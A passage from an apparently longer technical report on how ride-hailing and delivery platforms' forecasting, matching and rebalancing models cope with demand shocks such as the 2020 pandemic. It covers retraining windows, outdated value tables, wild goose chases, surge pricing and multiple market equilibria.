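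During the pandemic, the error score of models fitted to single stations and never retrained rose by an average of 0.75. The error score of the best model with daily retraining, which forecast all stations together, rose by 0.12. That model's error still took about a month and a half to settle, compared with about three months for retrained models that handled each station separately.

The difference in tasks probably explains the contrast with Chicago, where an unchanged model had largely caught up by June. The Chicago model forecast 15 minutes ahead from very recent counts, while the Bogotá models had to predict a whole week. Rebalancing is usually closer to the Chicago case, but decisions such as how many drivers to recruit need longer-range forecasts.

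Retraining also helps little if the disruption ends first. Caicedo and colleagues found that no model did significantly better than the rest during a month of protests in Bogotá in late 2019. The models also kept predicting passengers for closed stations, because their inputs didn't include closures. An operator that knew of a closure could have set those forecasts to zero by hand.

The grocery delivery company Instacart had a similar problem with the model it uses to predict whether an item will be on the shelf when a shopper arrives. The model learns from items that shoppers mark as found or not found. From mid-March 2020, customers emptied shelves of toilet paper, eggs and other staples. Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, reports that the company's accuracy measure fell from 93 to 61 per cent.

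Instacart had been training on several weeks of data and cut this to ten days at most, accepting less data so that it would be more recent. The section on detecting a change and forgetting old data covers the arithmetic of such windows. The company also updated its predictions every hour instead of every three hours, and retuned the model's settings. By June, accuracy was back to about 85 per cent, which recovered three-quarters of the loss. This recovery cannot all be attributed to the shorter window, because the company made several changes at once and stores were also restocking.

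In a later article on item availability during the pandemic, Instacart wrote that its model had struggled to keep up with fast-changing inventories. Another Instacart article describes a redesigned model that separates an item's general availability over 7 to 180 days from its recent trend. Using a long period helps with items that shoppers seldom look for, because ten days of data may include hardly any observations of them. A ride-hailing platform also has few observations in quiet districts.

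Instacart got more useful feedback from its model's mistakes than a ride-hailing platform does. When the model wrongly predicted that eggs were in stock, the shopper sent to buy them reported that they were missing. If a driver waits in the wrong zone, the platform learns that few riders are there, but not where the riders are.

### Borrowing from similar past periods

A platform can keep its old data and search it for periods that resemble the present. Kumar and Tiwari call their version of this "regime-calibrated repositioning", where repositioning means rebalancing and a regime is a four-hour block of past trips. Their library holds 373 blocks from New York taxi data, each with its demand over time and a sample of pickup and drop-off locations.

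The method compares the current block with those in the library on six measures of similarity, such as how much demand varies and how close the blocks are in time. A small neural network sets the weight of each measure. The method then blends the most similar blocks into a forecast and passes it to the rebalancing optimiser.

Kumar and Tiwari also derive an upper limit on the extra waiting that a wrong forecast can cause:

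$$\text{extra wait}\ \le\ (1+\mu L_A)\,L_Q\,\frac{\sum_z\lvert\hat\lambda_z-\lambda_z\rvert}{N}\ +\ \beta\,W_1(\hat p,p).$$

The first term measures demand error. It is the sum of the gaps between forecast requests $\hat\lambda_z$ and true requests $\lambda_z$ in each zone, divided by the true total $N$. The constant $\mu$ is the rate at which one vehicle serves requests, $L_A$ measures how strongly the plan responds to the forecast, and $L_Q$ measures how strongly waits respond to extra demand.

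The second term measures spatial mismatch. $W_1$, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average travel time needed to move pickups so that the forecast map matches the true one. The constant $\beta$ converts that travel time into waiting.

Suppose the example with 60 vehicles has 100 requests and the forecast total is correct. The gaps are 30, 0 and 30, so the fraction in the first term is 0.6. If zones A and C are 10 minutes apart, 30 per cent of pickups have to move 10 minutes, so $W_1$ is 3 minutes. If the zones were 20 minutes apart, $W_1$ would double to 6 minutes, but the first term would stay the same. An error in location therefore counts in both terms, but only the second depends on how far away the missing vehicles are.

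The limit can be far above the actual damage. If the forecast is twice the actual number of requests in every zone, the fraction equals 1, but the share-based plan stays the same and causes no extra waiting. After a collapse like the one in 2020, a large first term would not by itself mean that vehicles were in the wrong places.

The derivation treats each zone as a queue and makes four assumptions:

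1. every zone has enough vehicles for its requests, with a fixed margin to spare;
2. the number of vehicles in each zone is finite;
3. a small change in the forecast changes the plan only in proportion;
4. moving a share of pickups by a given distance changes the average wait by at most a fixed multiple of that distance.

The second holds for any fleet, but the first is the easiest for a shock to break. In the example, zone C has 12 vehicles where it needs 30. If the correct plan would have kept those 30 busy more than 40 per cent of the time, the 12 cannot keep up, the queue grows without limit, and the formula no longer applies. Even before that point, $L_Q$ can rise steeply. By Kumar and Tiwari's estimate, it could be 16 times as large when vehicles are busy 95 per cent of the time as when they are busy 80 per cent. The result also covers only one planning period, so it leaves out errors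 that carry over from one decision to the next.

Their simulation used trips from January and June 2024, with eight scenarios and ten random runs of each. Riders waited an average of 82.3 seconds with learned weights, compared with 85.3 seconds with weights that Kumar and Tiwari had tuned by hand. All of this gain came from the two New Year's Eve scenarios. In the other six, the hand-tuned weights did slightly better, averaging 72.3 seconds against 73.5. The learned weights may be most useful on unusual days, but the evidence for this is limited to one holiday.

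That comparison also used synthetic demand, which the method had generated from the retrieved blocks. When the simulator replayed recorded trips, the two sets of weights performed almost equally, at 92.5 seconds for the learned weights and 92.2 for the hand-tuned ones. On the same trips, the figure was 100.1 seconds for an older rebalancing method and 91.3 for a controller that could see future requests. The choice of optimiser therefore mattered more than the forecast in this ordinary market, where perfect foresight would have saved only about another second. The forecast could matter more in a market in shock, because the old shares are less accurate there.

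Kumar and Tiwari trained an earlier version of their method only to rank past periods by similarity. It ranked them better than the final version did, but riders waited longer. Two periods can have nearly the same rise and fall in demand but pickups in different parts of the city, and a ranking score may not penalise that difference enough to reflect its effect on riders. Kumar and Tiwari trained the final version on demand error, pickup location and shortage risk together, and chose it by its waiting times in the simulator. Like the results of Zhang and colleagues, this supports judging a forecaster by the decisions it leads to.

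Better retrieval cannot help much when the library contains no blocks that resemble current demand. The forecast is a weighted average of past blocks, so it cannot fall outside their range. If the business district had at least 40 per cent of pickups in every stored block, the forecast will give it at least 40 per cent, even if its true share has fallen to 20 per cent. Kumar and Tiwari's formula reflects this, since the limit on extra waiting rises with the distance between the retrieved blocks and current demand. A platform that relied on such a library in March 2020 would have had to wait until it had recorded blocks from the lockdown itself. A week of lockdown provides 42 four-hour blocks, but demand in New York collapsed in only about two weeks.

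## When the policy's estimates of value are out of date

A wrong forecast misplaces idle vehicles, but an outdated value function also misdirects vehicles carrying passengers, because it helps decide which trip each driver gets. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that DiDi's solver accounts for where a trip leaves the driver only through the value term. If that term is wrong, nothing else in the calculation corrects it.

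### How an old table picks a trip

Suppose a platform is still using a value function that it trained offline before a shock and stored as a table, with one value for each place and time. Azagirre and colleagues score a match by its *advantage*, which is the payment plus the change in the value of the driver's position, adjusted for cancellation:

$$\Delta = r+(1-p)\big(\gamma^{d}V(s')-V(s)\big).$$

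Here $r$ is the driver's expected payment from the match, $s$ is the origin, $s'$ is the destination, and $p$ is the probability that someone cancels. As before, $\gamma^{d}$ discounts for the length of the trip. After a cancellation the driver stays roughly in place, so the change in value counts only with probability $1-p$.

In the following example, there is no discounting and nobody cancels. A driver can take Trip A, which pays \$12 and ends downtown, or Trip B, which pays \$18 and ends in a residential area.

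| | Before the shock | After the shock | After the shock, with the old table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value downtown | \$150 | \$60 | \$150 |
| Value in the residential area | \$140 | \$80 | \$140 |
| Value at the origin | \$145 | \$70 | \$145 |
| Score of Trip A | 17 | 2 | 17 |
| Score of Trip B | 13 | 28 | 13 |
| Better score | A | B | A |

With the old table, the solver still picks Trip A, which costs the driver \$26 in expected earnings. The fares in the calculation are correct, but they don't offset the error in the values. If the solver sent many drivers downtown, each would lose more because they would compete for the same few riders.

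The risk of cancellation shrinks a trip's score. If Trip B had a 20 per cent chance of cancellation, its expected payment would be \$14.40 and its expected gain in value would be \$8 instead of \$10, so its score after the shock would be 22.4 instead of 28.

### Which errors change a match

When one driver chooses between two trips, the value at the origin appears in both scores and cancels out. Trip A wins if downtown is worth at least \$6 more than the residential area, enough to offset its lower fare. The difference is \$10 in the old table, but the true difference after the shock is −\$20. If the old values were all too high by the same amount, the solver would still pick the right trip.

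A proportional error, by contrast, can lead the policy to choose the wrong trip even when its old table ranks the places correctly. If the shock had halved all three values, downtown would still be worth more than the residential area, but only by \$5, and Trip B would be the better choice by \$1.

The value at the origin matters when the platform chooses between drivers. Suppose there is one request and two free drivers at the same distance from it, one downtown and one in the residential area. The solver sends the driver whose current position has the lower value, because that driver gives up less by leaving. With the old table, it sends the residential driver and leaves the other waiting downtown. Under the new values, sending the downtown driver is better by \$20. This mistake is especially likely in a collapse like that of spring 2020, when many drivers are free for each request.

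Discounting makes even a uniform error harmful. If every value is \$80 too high, and the discount multiplies the destination's value by 0.95 for a short trip and 0.85 for a long one, the old table underrates the short trip by \$4 and the long one by \$12. Long trips should be rated higher after demand collapses, because a driver who turns one down may wait a long time for another, but the old table still values the driver's time as if the city were busy. Long trips from Shenzhen's airport were among those that held up best in early 2020.

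The damage also depends on how heavily the platform weights changes in value. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues put fares and changes in value on a common scale and tuned a weight for each. In one large city, the weight on the change in value rose from 0.57 at the start of the day to 0.99 at the end, while the weight on the fare fell from 0.43 to 0.01. In a second city, the weight on the change in value rose from 0.24 to 0.81. The increase suits their system, which learns its values during the day and has little data in the early hours. If a platform used the first city's weights with an outdated value table, wrong values would almost completely override the fares by night.

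Some platforms write the value function by hand. *GenMatch* (2026), which tests a new matching method in five of DiDi's international cities, describes this as the conventional approach. In that approach, the system predicts the outcome of each possible pairing, combines the predictions into a score with the hand-written function, and passes the scores to a solver. A hand-written function can also go out of date, but engineers can change it without waiting for new data.

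### How much an old table is still worth

Values also shift in ordinary times, but an old table of values can still be useful. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Pattern Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning in Order Dispatching*, used 30 days of DiDi data from Chengdu, China, to estimate values separately for the first and second 15 days. The values changed considerably, but in more than 80 per cent of the pairs of states they compared, the state with the higher value in the first period still had the higher value in the second.

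They then simulated matching on the 11 weekdays of the second period. Errors in the old table reduced earnings, but matching with it still earned more than matching on fares alone, which did worst of all the methods they tried. Some methods for transferring a policy to new conditions rely on this stability in the ranking.

After a modest change, an old table may well be better than none. The shock of 2020 was more disruptive because it could reverse the ranking of whole types of district. In Manhattan, dense commercial zones lost a larger share of their taxi trips than denser residential zones did. That could have reversed the zones' values, but it doesn't prove that it did, because values also depend on how many drivers were competing in each zone.

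In simulations of three cities, Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues found that a value function trained offline raised drivers' total income by 1.5 to 3.1 per cent over matching that only minimised pickup distance. If errors after a shock reduced income by more than this ordinary gain, drivers in those cities would have been better off with the simpler rule.

### Trained policies on unfamiliar days

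Several simulation studies have trained a policy on one set of conditions and run it unchanged on another. These policies move idle vehicles instead of choosing trips, but they also depend on what a position was worth in the training data.

Skordilis, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *A Modular and Transferable Reinforcement Learning Framework for the Fleet Rebalancing Problem*, trained a policy on Chicago ride-hailing trips from one day, Friday 13 September 2019. To save computing time, they used 100 vehicles and about 1,500 trips, or 1 per cent of the total. Once an hour, a neural network received the time of day and the numbers of free vehicles and recent requests in each of 25 squares, each about a mile wide. It then placed imaginary requests in some of the squares to draw free vehicles there. Training rewarded the policy for shortening riders' waits.

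They then ran the policy on all the trips from that day and seven others, with 10,000 vehicles and no further training. They compared it with no rebalancing and with a simple rule that sends vehicles to where requests are forecast for the next hour. One version of the rule had a perfect forecast, and the other used the requests from 13 September as its forecast for every day.

| Day in 2019 | Trips | Average wait without rebalancing (min) | Change with learned policy | Change with reused forecast | Change with perfect forecast |
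|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fri 13 Sep (training day) | 150,493 | 1.38 | −38% | −17% | −34% |
| Sat 14 Sep | 174,350 | 1.13 | −17% | −3% | −23% |
| Tue 17 Sep | 92,601 | 0.94 | −44% | −46% | −57% |
| Fri 20 Sep | 144,849 | 0.87 | −34% | −24% | −47% |
| Fri 1 Mar | 156,955 | 1.39 | −23% | −22% | −31% |
| Fri 7 Jun | 146,131 | 1.25 | −25% | −19% | −34% |
| Fri 6 Dec | 172,392 | 1.50 | −22% | −13% | −23% |
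| Mon 2 Sep (Labor Day) | 70,884 | 0.79 | −5% | −13% | −22% |

The policy transferred well to every unfamiliar day except Labor Day, achieving at least 70 per cent of the reduction in waits that the rule achieved with a perfect forecast. On Labor Day, a public holiday with fewer than half the trips of the training day, it achieved only about a quarter of the rule's reduction, cutting waits by 5 per cent, or roughly two seconds. The rule did better than the policy that day even with the reused forecast, which came from the same Friday as the policy's training data.

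Lower demand alone probably doesn't explain the poor result on Labor Day. The policy made its largest percentage cut in waits on Tuesday 17 September, when there were 38 per cent fewer trips than on the training day. A holiday also changes where and when people travel. The policy's inputs included current request counts, but it had learned to respond to them in a market with 15 trips per vehicle, and Labor Day had seven. One holiday in one simulator is weak evidence, though it is the closest of these tests to a collapse in demand.

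Badly chosen moves can make waits much longer. When Skordilis and colleagues sent vehicles to random places, waits on the seven unfamiliar days rose by 19 to 81 per cent. With 1,500 requests and fewer than 75 vehicles, even the learned policy and the perfect forecast led to longer waits than no rebalancing, presumably because the fleet had few vehicles to spare. Platforms short of drivers in 2021 might therefore have done better to rebalance less, however good their forecasts were.

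Chaudhari, Byers and Terzi (2020), in *Learn to Earn*, tested small changes in demand combined with larger changes in the number of drivers. Their policy tells a New York taxi driver whether to wait or where to go, based on the zone and the time of day, with no live information about demand. They trained it on the fourth Tuesday of September 2015, with 288,000 rides and 7,000 drivers, and ran it on the month's other Tuesdays with 4,000 to 10,000 drivers.

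For comparison, they trained a new policy for each combination of day and fleet size, and measured how much more of the demand it served than the old policy. In one case, the old policy faced about 7,000 extra rides with 1,000 fewer drivers. They report that the old policy generally did nearly as well as the new ones, but did worse when there were far too few drivers. They therefore recommend training with more drivers than the minimum needed.

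This test shows that a fixed policy can cope with ordinary variation between weeks. But 7,000 extra rides is a rise of only 2.4 per cent, and Tuesdays in the same month tend to have similar patterns. The measure could also miss much of the harm when demand collapses, because a poor policy may still serve most requests when taxis far outnumber passengers, even if many drivers are waiting in the wrong places.

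### A minimum spread of vehicles

Jusup and colleagues simulated a surge in demand in one part of a city. The simulation covered 18,000 vehicles in central Shenzhen from 4 pm to 10 pm, with demand estimated from 2016 taxi data. Their method, mean-field reinforcement learning, models how each vehicle interacts with the distribution of the whole fleet instead of with every other vehicle separately, which makes it practical to train a policy for so many vehicles.

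A policy that only tries to keep vehicles busy will crowd them into the places where riders usually are. Jusup and colleagues therefore add an *accessibility constraint*, which sets a minimum spread of available vehicles across the city. They measure spread by entropy. In a version with separate zones, if zone $z$ has a share $q_z$ of the available vehicles, the constraint is

$$H=-\sum_z q_z\log q_z\ \ge\ \rho\,H_{\max}.$$

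The entropy $H$ reaches its maximum, $H_{\max}$, when every zone has the same share. The constraint becomes stricter as $\rho$ rises from 0 to 1. With four zones, shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent give 68 per cent of the maximum entropy, which satisfies a constraint with $\rho=0.5$ but violates one with $\rho=0.85$. Shares of 50, 17, 17 and 16 per cent give about 90 per cent of the maximum and satisfy both. The Shenzhen version uses a continuous map and gives no weight to places such as rivers and parks.

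The training reward includes a multiple of $\log(H-\rho H_{\max})$, which falls without limit as the spread $H$ approaches its minimum, $\rho H_{\max}$. The trained policies therefore stay well above that minimum. Under normal demand, raising $\rho$ from 0 to 0.5 reduced vehicle use by less than 5 per cent in the best case.

The constrained policies coped with mild disturbances. Small random changes in demand, or a shuffled order of busy and quiet periods, hardly affected the share of zones with a vehicle available. Jusup and colleagues also started the evening with vehicles spread evenly, whereas the constrained policies had trained with vehicles placed where riders were. At first, one policy with $\rho=0.5$ served almost 20 per cent fewer zones well, while the policy with $\rho=0.85$ barely changed. All the policies they tested recovered as the evening went on.

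The main test added a burst of requests between 8 pm and 9 pm in four north-eastern zones that normally had very few. In the mild version, with 1,300 requests, the constrained policies served 70 to 85 per cent. Without rebalancing, or with either of two conventional optimisers, the fleet served only 30 to 40 per cent. In the extreme version, with 5,200 requests, even the constrained policies served less than half. Their pickup distances were shorter than the benchmarks' in both versions, but only slightly in the extreme one. The study's conclusion gives the 70 to 85 per cent range for extreme shocks, but the detailed results give it only for the mild one.

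The policy with $\rho=0.85$ did best in both versions. A policy trained with no constraint did worse than even no rebalancing, and worst overall, because it had kept vehicles close to the usual demand and left few near the burst. The constraint keeps some vehicles within reach when the value estimates are wrong, though it doesn't make the estimates more accurate, and it helps only until the surge exhausts the nearby supply.

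If demand collapsed across the whole city instead, vehicles spread across quiet districts would spend more time empty, and human drivers would bear much of that cost. The constraint might be more useful during the recovery, when riders return to districts that had low estimated value in the old data.

### March 2020 and the limits of simulation

The accounts of learned matching from Lyft, Uber and DiDi discussed so far contain no before-and-after measurement of a deployed policy in March 2020. Uber and DiDi may hold such data, but Lyft could not have measured its learned system then, because it started the project in early 2020 and launched the system in late 2021.

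The measurement would have been difficult in any case. A simple comparison of results before and after the collapse would mostly reflect the loss of riders. Platforms usually switch a policy on and off and compare the hours with it to the hours without it. In the simplified design that Azagirre and colleagues describe, Lyft assigns the hours partly at random in the first week and reverses the assignment in the second, so that each hour of the week occurs once with the policy and once without. The reversal relies on supply and demand following much the same pattern each week, as they normally do. In mid-March 2020 they did not, so the two weeks would not have been comparable and the estimate would have been much less precise.

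Simulations solve this problem by running different policies on the same demand, but they leave out much of how people respond. In Wan et al.'s simulator, drivers log on at the times in the historical data, whichever policy is running. Skordilis et al. and Jusup et al. fix the fleet size when testing changed demand, while Chaudhari et al. vary it by hand. No driver in these simulations quits because earnings are too low, although most of New York's drivers stopped working within weeks in 2020.

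Simulated riders don't change their habits either. They give up after 30 minutes in the Chicago study and five in the Shenzhen study, but a bad experience has no effect on later demand. A real rider who can't get a car may stop opening the app or start driving, as some former taxi passengers in Shenzhen probably did.

These omissions could bias the results in either direction. When some drivers quit, the others face less competition, so an outdated policy may hurt them less than a simulation with a fixed fleet would predict. But if bad matches make people leave, the policy adds to the decline, and the correct values change again while the platform is still learning them.

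The simulated shocks are also short. The burst in Shenzhen lasts an hour, and each day in the Chicago study starts at midnight with vehicles placed at random. Mistakes therefore never carry over to the next day's fleet, and the tests end before anyone retrains the policy on the trips those mistakes produced.

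## How the market can settle in a bad state

These simulations leave out the responses of drivers and riders, which usually steady a market. Under some conditions, however, those responses keep the market in a bad state after the shock that caused it has passed.

The best-known case is the *wild goose chase*, in which long pickups tie up drivers and so make later pickups longer. Drivers also earn less because they spend less time carrying paying riders, so some log off, leaving the remaining idle drivers even further apart.

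Richard Arnott noticed this possibility in a 1996 study of dispatched taxis but treated it as a theoretical curiosity. Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2017), in *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase*, argued that it is a real danger for ride-hailing apps and looked for it in Uber's data. They later published a revised version as *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing* (2025).

### Two ways to supply the same trips

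At any moment, each of the $L$ drivers at work is idle, on the way to a rider, or carrying one. Suppose the market completes $Q$ trips a minute, with an average pickup time of $T$ minutes and an average trip of $t$ minutes. Then $TQ$ drivers are on the way to a rider and $tQ$ are carrying one, for the same reason that a shop with two customers arriving each minute and staying ten minutes has twenty customers inside. With $I$ idle drivers, the total is

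$$L = I + TQ + tQ .$$

Short pickups require many idle drivers, so the number needed, $I(T)$, falls as the pickup time rises. Solving for $Q$ gives the number of trips per minute that $L$ drivers can supply:

$$S(T,L)=\frac{L-I(T)}{t+T}.$$

The rate of completed trips equals the number of busy drivers divided by the time each trip keeps a driver busy. Longer pickups increase both. At first the number of busy drivers grows faster, because fewer drivers have to stand idle. Later the extra driving takes up more time than the reduced idling frees, so the trip rate falls.

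An example market has 100 drivers, 15-minute trips and $I(T)=400/T^2$. $T$ is squared because, in a flat city, halving the distance to the nearest driver takes four times as many idle drivers.

| Pickup time (min) | Idle drivers | Drivers on the way | Drivers carrying a rider | Trips per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44 | 9 | 46 | 3.1 |
| 5.7 | 12 | 24 | 64 | 4.2 |
| 17 | 1 | 52 | 46 | 3.1 |

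Supply peaks at about 4.2 trips a minute, when pickups take just under six minutes. The same drivers can supply 3.1 trips a minute with pickups of either 3 or 17 minutes. When pickups take 17 minutes, more than half of the drivers are driving empty towards a rider. Castillo and colleagues use the term "wild goose chase" for any state in which pickups take longer than they do at the peak.

Demand determines where on this curve the market ends up. Suppose that 4 people a minute would request a ride if a car were already at the door, and that each minute of pickup time puts off 2.5 per cent of them. The market then settles at 3.5-minute pickups and about 3.6 trips a minute. If demand rises by half while fares and the number of drivers stay the same, it settles at 22-minute pickups and 2.7 trips a minute, about a quarter fewer. Each driver's earnings fall by the same proportion, so some drivers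 would probably leave, reducing supply further.

A taxi that riders hail in the street has no pickup journey, so the $TQ$ term disappears and supply no longer falls when waits become long. New York's yellow taxis could therefore be scarce in a recovery without this kind of collapse, but the app services lacked that protection.

### Signs of it in Manhattan

Castillo and colleagues use *slack*, the number of idle drivers divided by the number on the way to a rider, to find wild goose chases in real data. In their theory, a chase begins when slack falls below a threshold equal to the percentage by which pickup times shorten when the number of idle drivers rises by 1 per cent. In the example above, the threshold is 0.5, which is also the slack at the peak, when 12 drivers are idle and 24 are on the way. For Manhattan, they estimated a threshold between 0.25 and 0.5, depending on traffic and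 the number of drivers.

Their data cover Uber trips in Manhattan from December 2016 to February 2017, in half-hour periods. They sorted the periods into five groups by the number of drivers working, to compare periods with similar supply. When few drivers were working, completed trips rose with pickup times up to about five minutes and then fell, as the formula predicts. Slack was below 0.5 in 11.4 per cent of all periods and below 0.25 in 1.4 per cent. When slack was above 5, between 10 and 15 per cent of requests did not end in a completed trip. That share rose steeply once slack fell below about 0.5, mostly because riders cancelled.

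Any theory would predict some of this, since pickups take longer when fewer drivers are idle. The sudden worsening near the predicted threshold is better evidence. But periods with few idle drivers may also differ in other ways, such as weather or traffic, and sorting by the number of drivers doesn't remove those differences.

The downturn in trips was clearest when few drivers were working, and Castillo and colleagues suggest that Uber had less data from such times to tune its prices with. Fares also rose strongly only once slack fell below about 0.3, although service was already getting worse at 0.5. After a shock, a city with a depleted fleet can spend weeks in conditions that were rare when engineers tuned the system.

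### Raising prices or turning riders away

*Surge pricing* raises fares when ride requests exceed the supply of drivers. If a higher fare deters a fifth of would-be riders in the high-demand example, pickup times fall from 22 minutes to 5, and the same 100 drivers complete 4.2 trips a minute instead of 2.7. The higher fare should also attract more drivers, which the example leaves out.

Castillo and colleagues fitted their model to the Manhattan data to measure how wrong prices affect welfare, meaning what trips are worth to riders minus what it costs drivers to provide them. Fares 30 per cent below the best level reduced welfare by 41 per cent, while fares 30 per cent above it reduced welfare by less than 4 per cent. They calculated that a platform that had to charge one price all week would therefore choose one above the best price for all but seven of the hours they examined. They conclude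 that surge pricing mainly allows lower fares at quiet times.

A platform could also refuse some requests. Refusing at random would work, but it turns away people who badly need a ride along with people who could easily walk. Limiting the matching radius, the greatest distance at which the platform will match a driver with a rider, is better targeted because it refuses the trips that would occupy a driver longest. Uber already had a limit of about 20 minutes' drive, which it used only to prevent extreme cases. Castillo and colleagues object that a tighter limit would make the service unreliable and that riders waiting for a match would open a competitor's app. In the published version, they accept that some changes to matching can prevent the chase but find that surge pricing performs better. Knoepfle worked at Uber when they wrote the draft, and the argument supports Uber's existing practice,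 though it doesn't rest only on Uber's claims.

DiDi's penalty for long pickups is a softer version of the radius limit. If engineers tune such a penalty for a market with plenty of idle drivers, it could allow pickups that are too long when few drivers are idle.

Drivers can cause the shortages that trigger surge pricing. *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (Schröder, Storch et al., 2020) analyses a game in which two drivers can switch off their apps, wait for the fare to rise and switch them on again. Both drivers gain by doing this if riders are plentiful and not very sensitive to price, but if riders are few, a driver who goes offline risks losing the trip to the other.

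They then recorded about 28 million Uber price estimates on 137 routes in mid-2019. Several routes had repeated short price spikes like those at Reagan National Airport in Washington, where earlier reports had described drivers going offline together. This similarity does not prove that drivers caused the other spikes, but it does mean that neither an operator nor a learning system should automatically treat a surge as a sign of more riders.

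### Why recovery is the dangerous phase

When demand collapsed in early 2020, there were too many idle drivers for a wild goose chase. It becomes a risk when riders return before drivers do. The fleet is then small, its idle drivers are far apart, and each new request takes one of the few left.

A smaller fleet can also supply fewer trips per driver. With 50 drivers instead of 100 in the same example, supply peaks at 1.9 trips a minute instead of 4.2, and the best pickup time rises to 7.5 minutes. A market whose riders and drivers have both returned halfway is therefore still worse off than before the shock.

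During the driver shortage of 2021, drivers told The Markup they were driving further than usual to pick up riders. WHYY's *Lyft and Uber prices are high* describes a traveller whose apps quoted about \$150 and a half-hour wait.

Long pickups are consistent with a wild goose chase, but a chase at unchanged fares would also lower drivers' earnings. Lyft's finance chief instead described record driver earnings in most US cities that spring. The most likely explanation is that riders paid higher fares, which kept most of the market from reaching the worst region. Chases could still have occurred in particular districts or at particular hours without showing up in city-wide averages.

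In a slump, low fares do little harm because many drivers are idle and any extra rider helps. A pricing policy that learns from recent data, fitted to those months, would presumably start the recovery with fares too low, which would do more harm at that point than fares that are too high.

### One resting point or several

Economists call a market state an *equilibrium* if nothing pushes the market out of it. They disagree about how many equilibria a ride-hailing market has at a given fare. The number determines whether a temporary intervention, such as a month of driver bonuses, can permanently fix a market.

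Castillo and Weyl (2016) argued in an early draft of *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase* that when prices are too low for the level of demand, the wild goose chase is the only equilibrium. In the more cautious 2017 draft, Castillo and colleagues still argued that high demand at fixed prices leaves only bad equilibria, but they could not rule out multiple equilibria in general. For cases where the model has more than one, they assumed that the market reaches the one with the most trips. Their calibrations for Manhattan always gave a single equilibrium, so they never needed this assumption.

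*Repositioning, Ride-matching, and Abandonment in On-demand Ride-hailing Platforms* (Li, Dimakis and Courcoubetis, 2025) finds up to three equilibria in a single district. It uses a *mean-field game*, a model in which each of a very large number of drivers responds to the average behaviour of the rest. The platform matches each request with the nearest idle driver, and riders leave if they aren't matched soon enough. When drivers are scarce enough, there is only one equilibrium, in which riders queue. Above a certain density of drivers, there are two more, in which every rider gets a car, though pickup times differ between the two. The bad equilibrium, with queues, is still possible above that density, so the market may stay in it even after the platform has recruited enough drivers for the better ones.

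In Li and colleagues' numerical example, several equilibria exist near 25 vehicles per square kilometre if the matching radius is 2 kilometres or more. The loss in the bad equilibrium is only 5 to 10 per cent, but it becomes much larger if riders are very impatient, and in the extreme case it has no limit. A fixed radius doesn't reliably remove the bad equilibrium, but Li and colleagues prove that a radius that adjusts to the rate at which drivers become available leaves only one equilibrium. Their model holds the number of drivers fixed, so drivers can't leave, and it omits surge pricing, the remedy that Castillo and colleagues favour.

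Other recent models also allow several equilibria. The 2026 text of *A Markovian Traffic Equilibrium Model for Ride-Hailing*, in which drivers choose both trips and routes, proves uniqueness only for a special road network and leaves open the possibility of several equilibria in general. *Idle wage as a tool to regulate the relationship between ride-hailing platforms* (2024) says multiple equilibria are often found, with at most one for each level of demand once the platform has set its terms.

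The formula for trips supplied lets us compare two cities that each have 100 drivers, as before, and differ only in their riders. In City A, 3.5 people a minute request a ride as long as pickups take under 20 minutes. As pickup times rise from 20 to 25 minutes, that number falls steadily to zero. City B has the high demand from the earlier example. In both cities, a bonus brings in 30 extra drivers for a while and then ends.

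| | Before the bonus | During the bonus | After the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| City A | 21-minute pickups, 2.7 trips a minute | 2.4-minute pickups, 3.5 trips | 3.3-minute pickups, 3.5 trips |
| City B | 22-minute pickups, 2.7 trips a minute | 3.8-minute pickups, 5.4 trips | 22-minute pickups, 2.7 trips |

City A has a good equilibrium with pickup times of 3.3 minutes, a bad one at 21 minutes, and an unstable one at about 13. If pickups take slightly longer than 13 minutes, requests arrive faster than drivers complete trips, so the number of idle drivers falls and pickup times rise to 21 minutes. If pickups take slightly less, the number of idle drivers grows again and pickup times fall to 3.3 minutes without further help. The bonus therefore only has to bring pickup times below about 13 minutes. City B has no good equilibrium with 100 drivers, so its improvement ends when the bonus does.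 A lasting improvement there requires higher fares or a permanently larger fleet.

Before the bonus, the two cities look almost the same from the outside. An operator could tell them apart only by offering the bonus and watching what happens when it ends.

The table assumes that the extra drivers leave when the bonus ends. In City B, though, each driver completes over 50% more trips during the bonus than before it. If the extra drivers stayed for that reason, the good state would last. That would mean the market had a second equilibrium after all, one that depends on how many people choose to drive.

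### Gaps that widen by themselves

In *The Increasing Gap Dynamics in a General Spatial Matching Model*, Fielbaum, Cominetti and Correa (2026) doubt that a market would stay in the good equilibrium even if it got there. They argue that matching itself makes the spread of idle cars uneven, whereas the usual models assume that the spread is even or random.

If four idle cars are equally spaced around a circular road one kilometre long, the gaps between them are each 250 metres, and a new rider is on average 62.5 metres from the nearest car. When one car takes a rider, it leaves a gap of 500 metres. If another car then becomes free in the middle of one of the 250-metre gaps, there are again four idle cars, but the average distance has risen to about 86 metres. The next rider is most likely to appear in the largest gap, and taking a car from its edge widens it further.

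They prove that a random spread of cars on the circle tends to get worse in this way. They also simulated 1,500 vehicles in Manhattan, using requests from a real morning peak that they stretched over five hours so that the fleet could serve everyone. Waits rose even as the number of idle vehicles grew, because those vehicles became less evenly spread. On a simpler artificial network, matching in batches every six minutes didn't stop the process.

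They conclude from this that a market drifts out of the good equilibrium and into the wild goose chase. If so, the effect of a temporary push would fade even in City A. But they prove that the system has a single long-run state only for a model in which a new idle car immediately replaces each matched one. That model leaves out the shrinking supply of idle drivers that makes a chase self-reinforcing. The Manhattan simulation includes this shrinking supply but starts with idle vehicles evenly spread, so it doesn't test whether a market that starts in a bad state would reach the same long-run state.

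Rebalancing can close the gaps, and an operator who keeps doing it might keep the market in the good state. Fielbaum and colleagues warn that rebalancing may help little when demand is high, because few vehicles are idle then.

### Thin markets lose their edges first

A market can also settle into a state in which drivers serve the centre of a city well but its outskirts poorly. *Spatial Distribution of Supply and the Role of Market Thickness* (Ghili and Kumar, 2021) studies how drivers choose where to work. A driver in a district waits for a request and then drives to the rider. Having more drivers in the district makes the wait longer, because they compete for requests. It also makes the drive shorter, because the drivers are spread over the district and each gets requests from closer by.

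In a simplified version of their model, a driver's total unpaid time per trip in district $i$ is

$$W_i=\frac{n_i}{\lambda_i}+\frac{k}{n_i},$$

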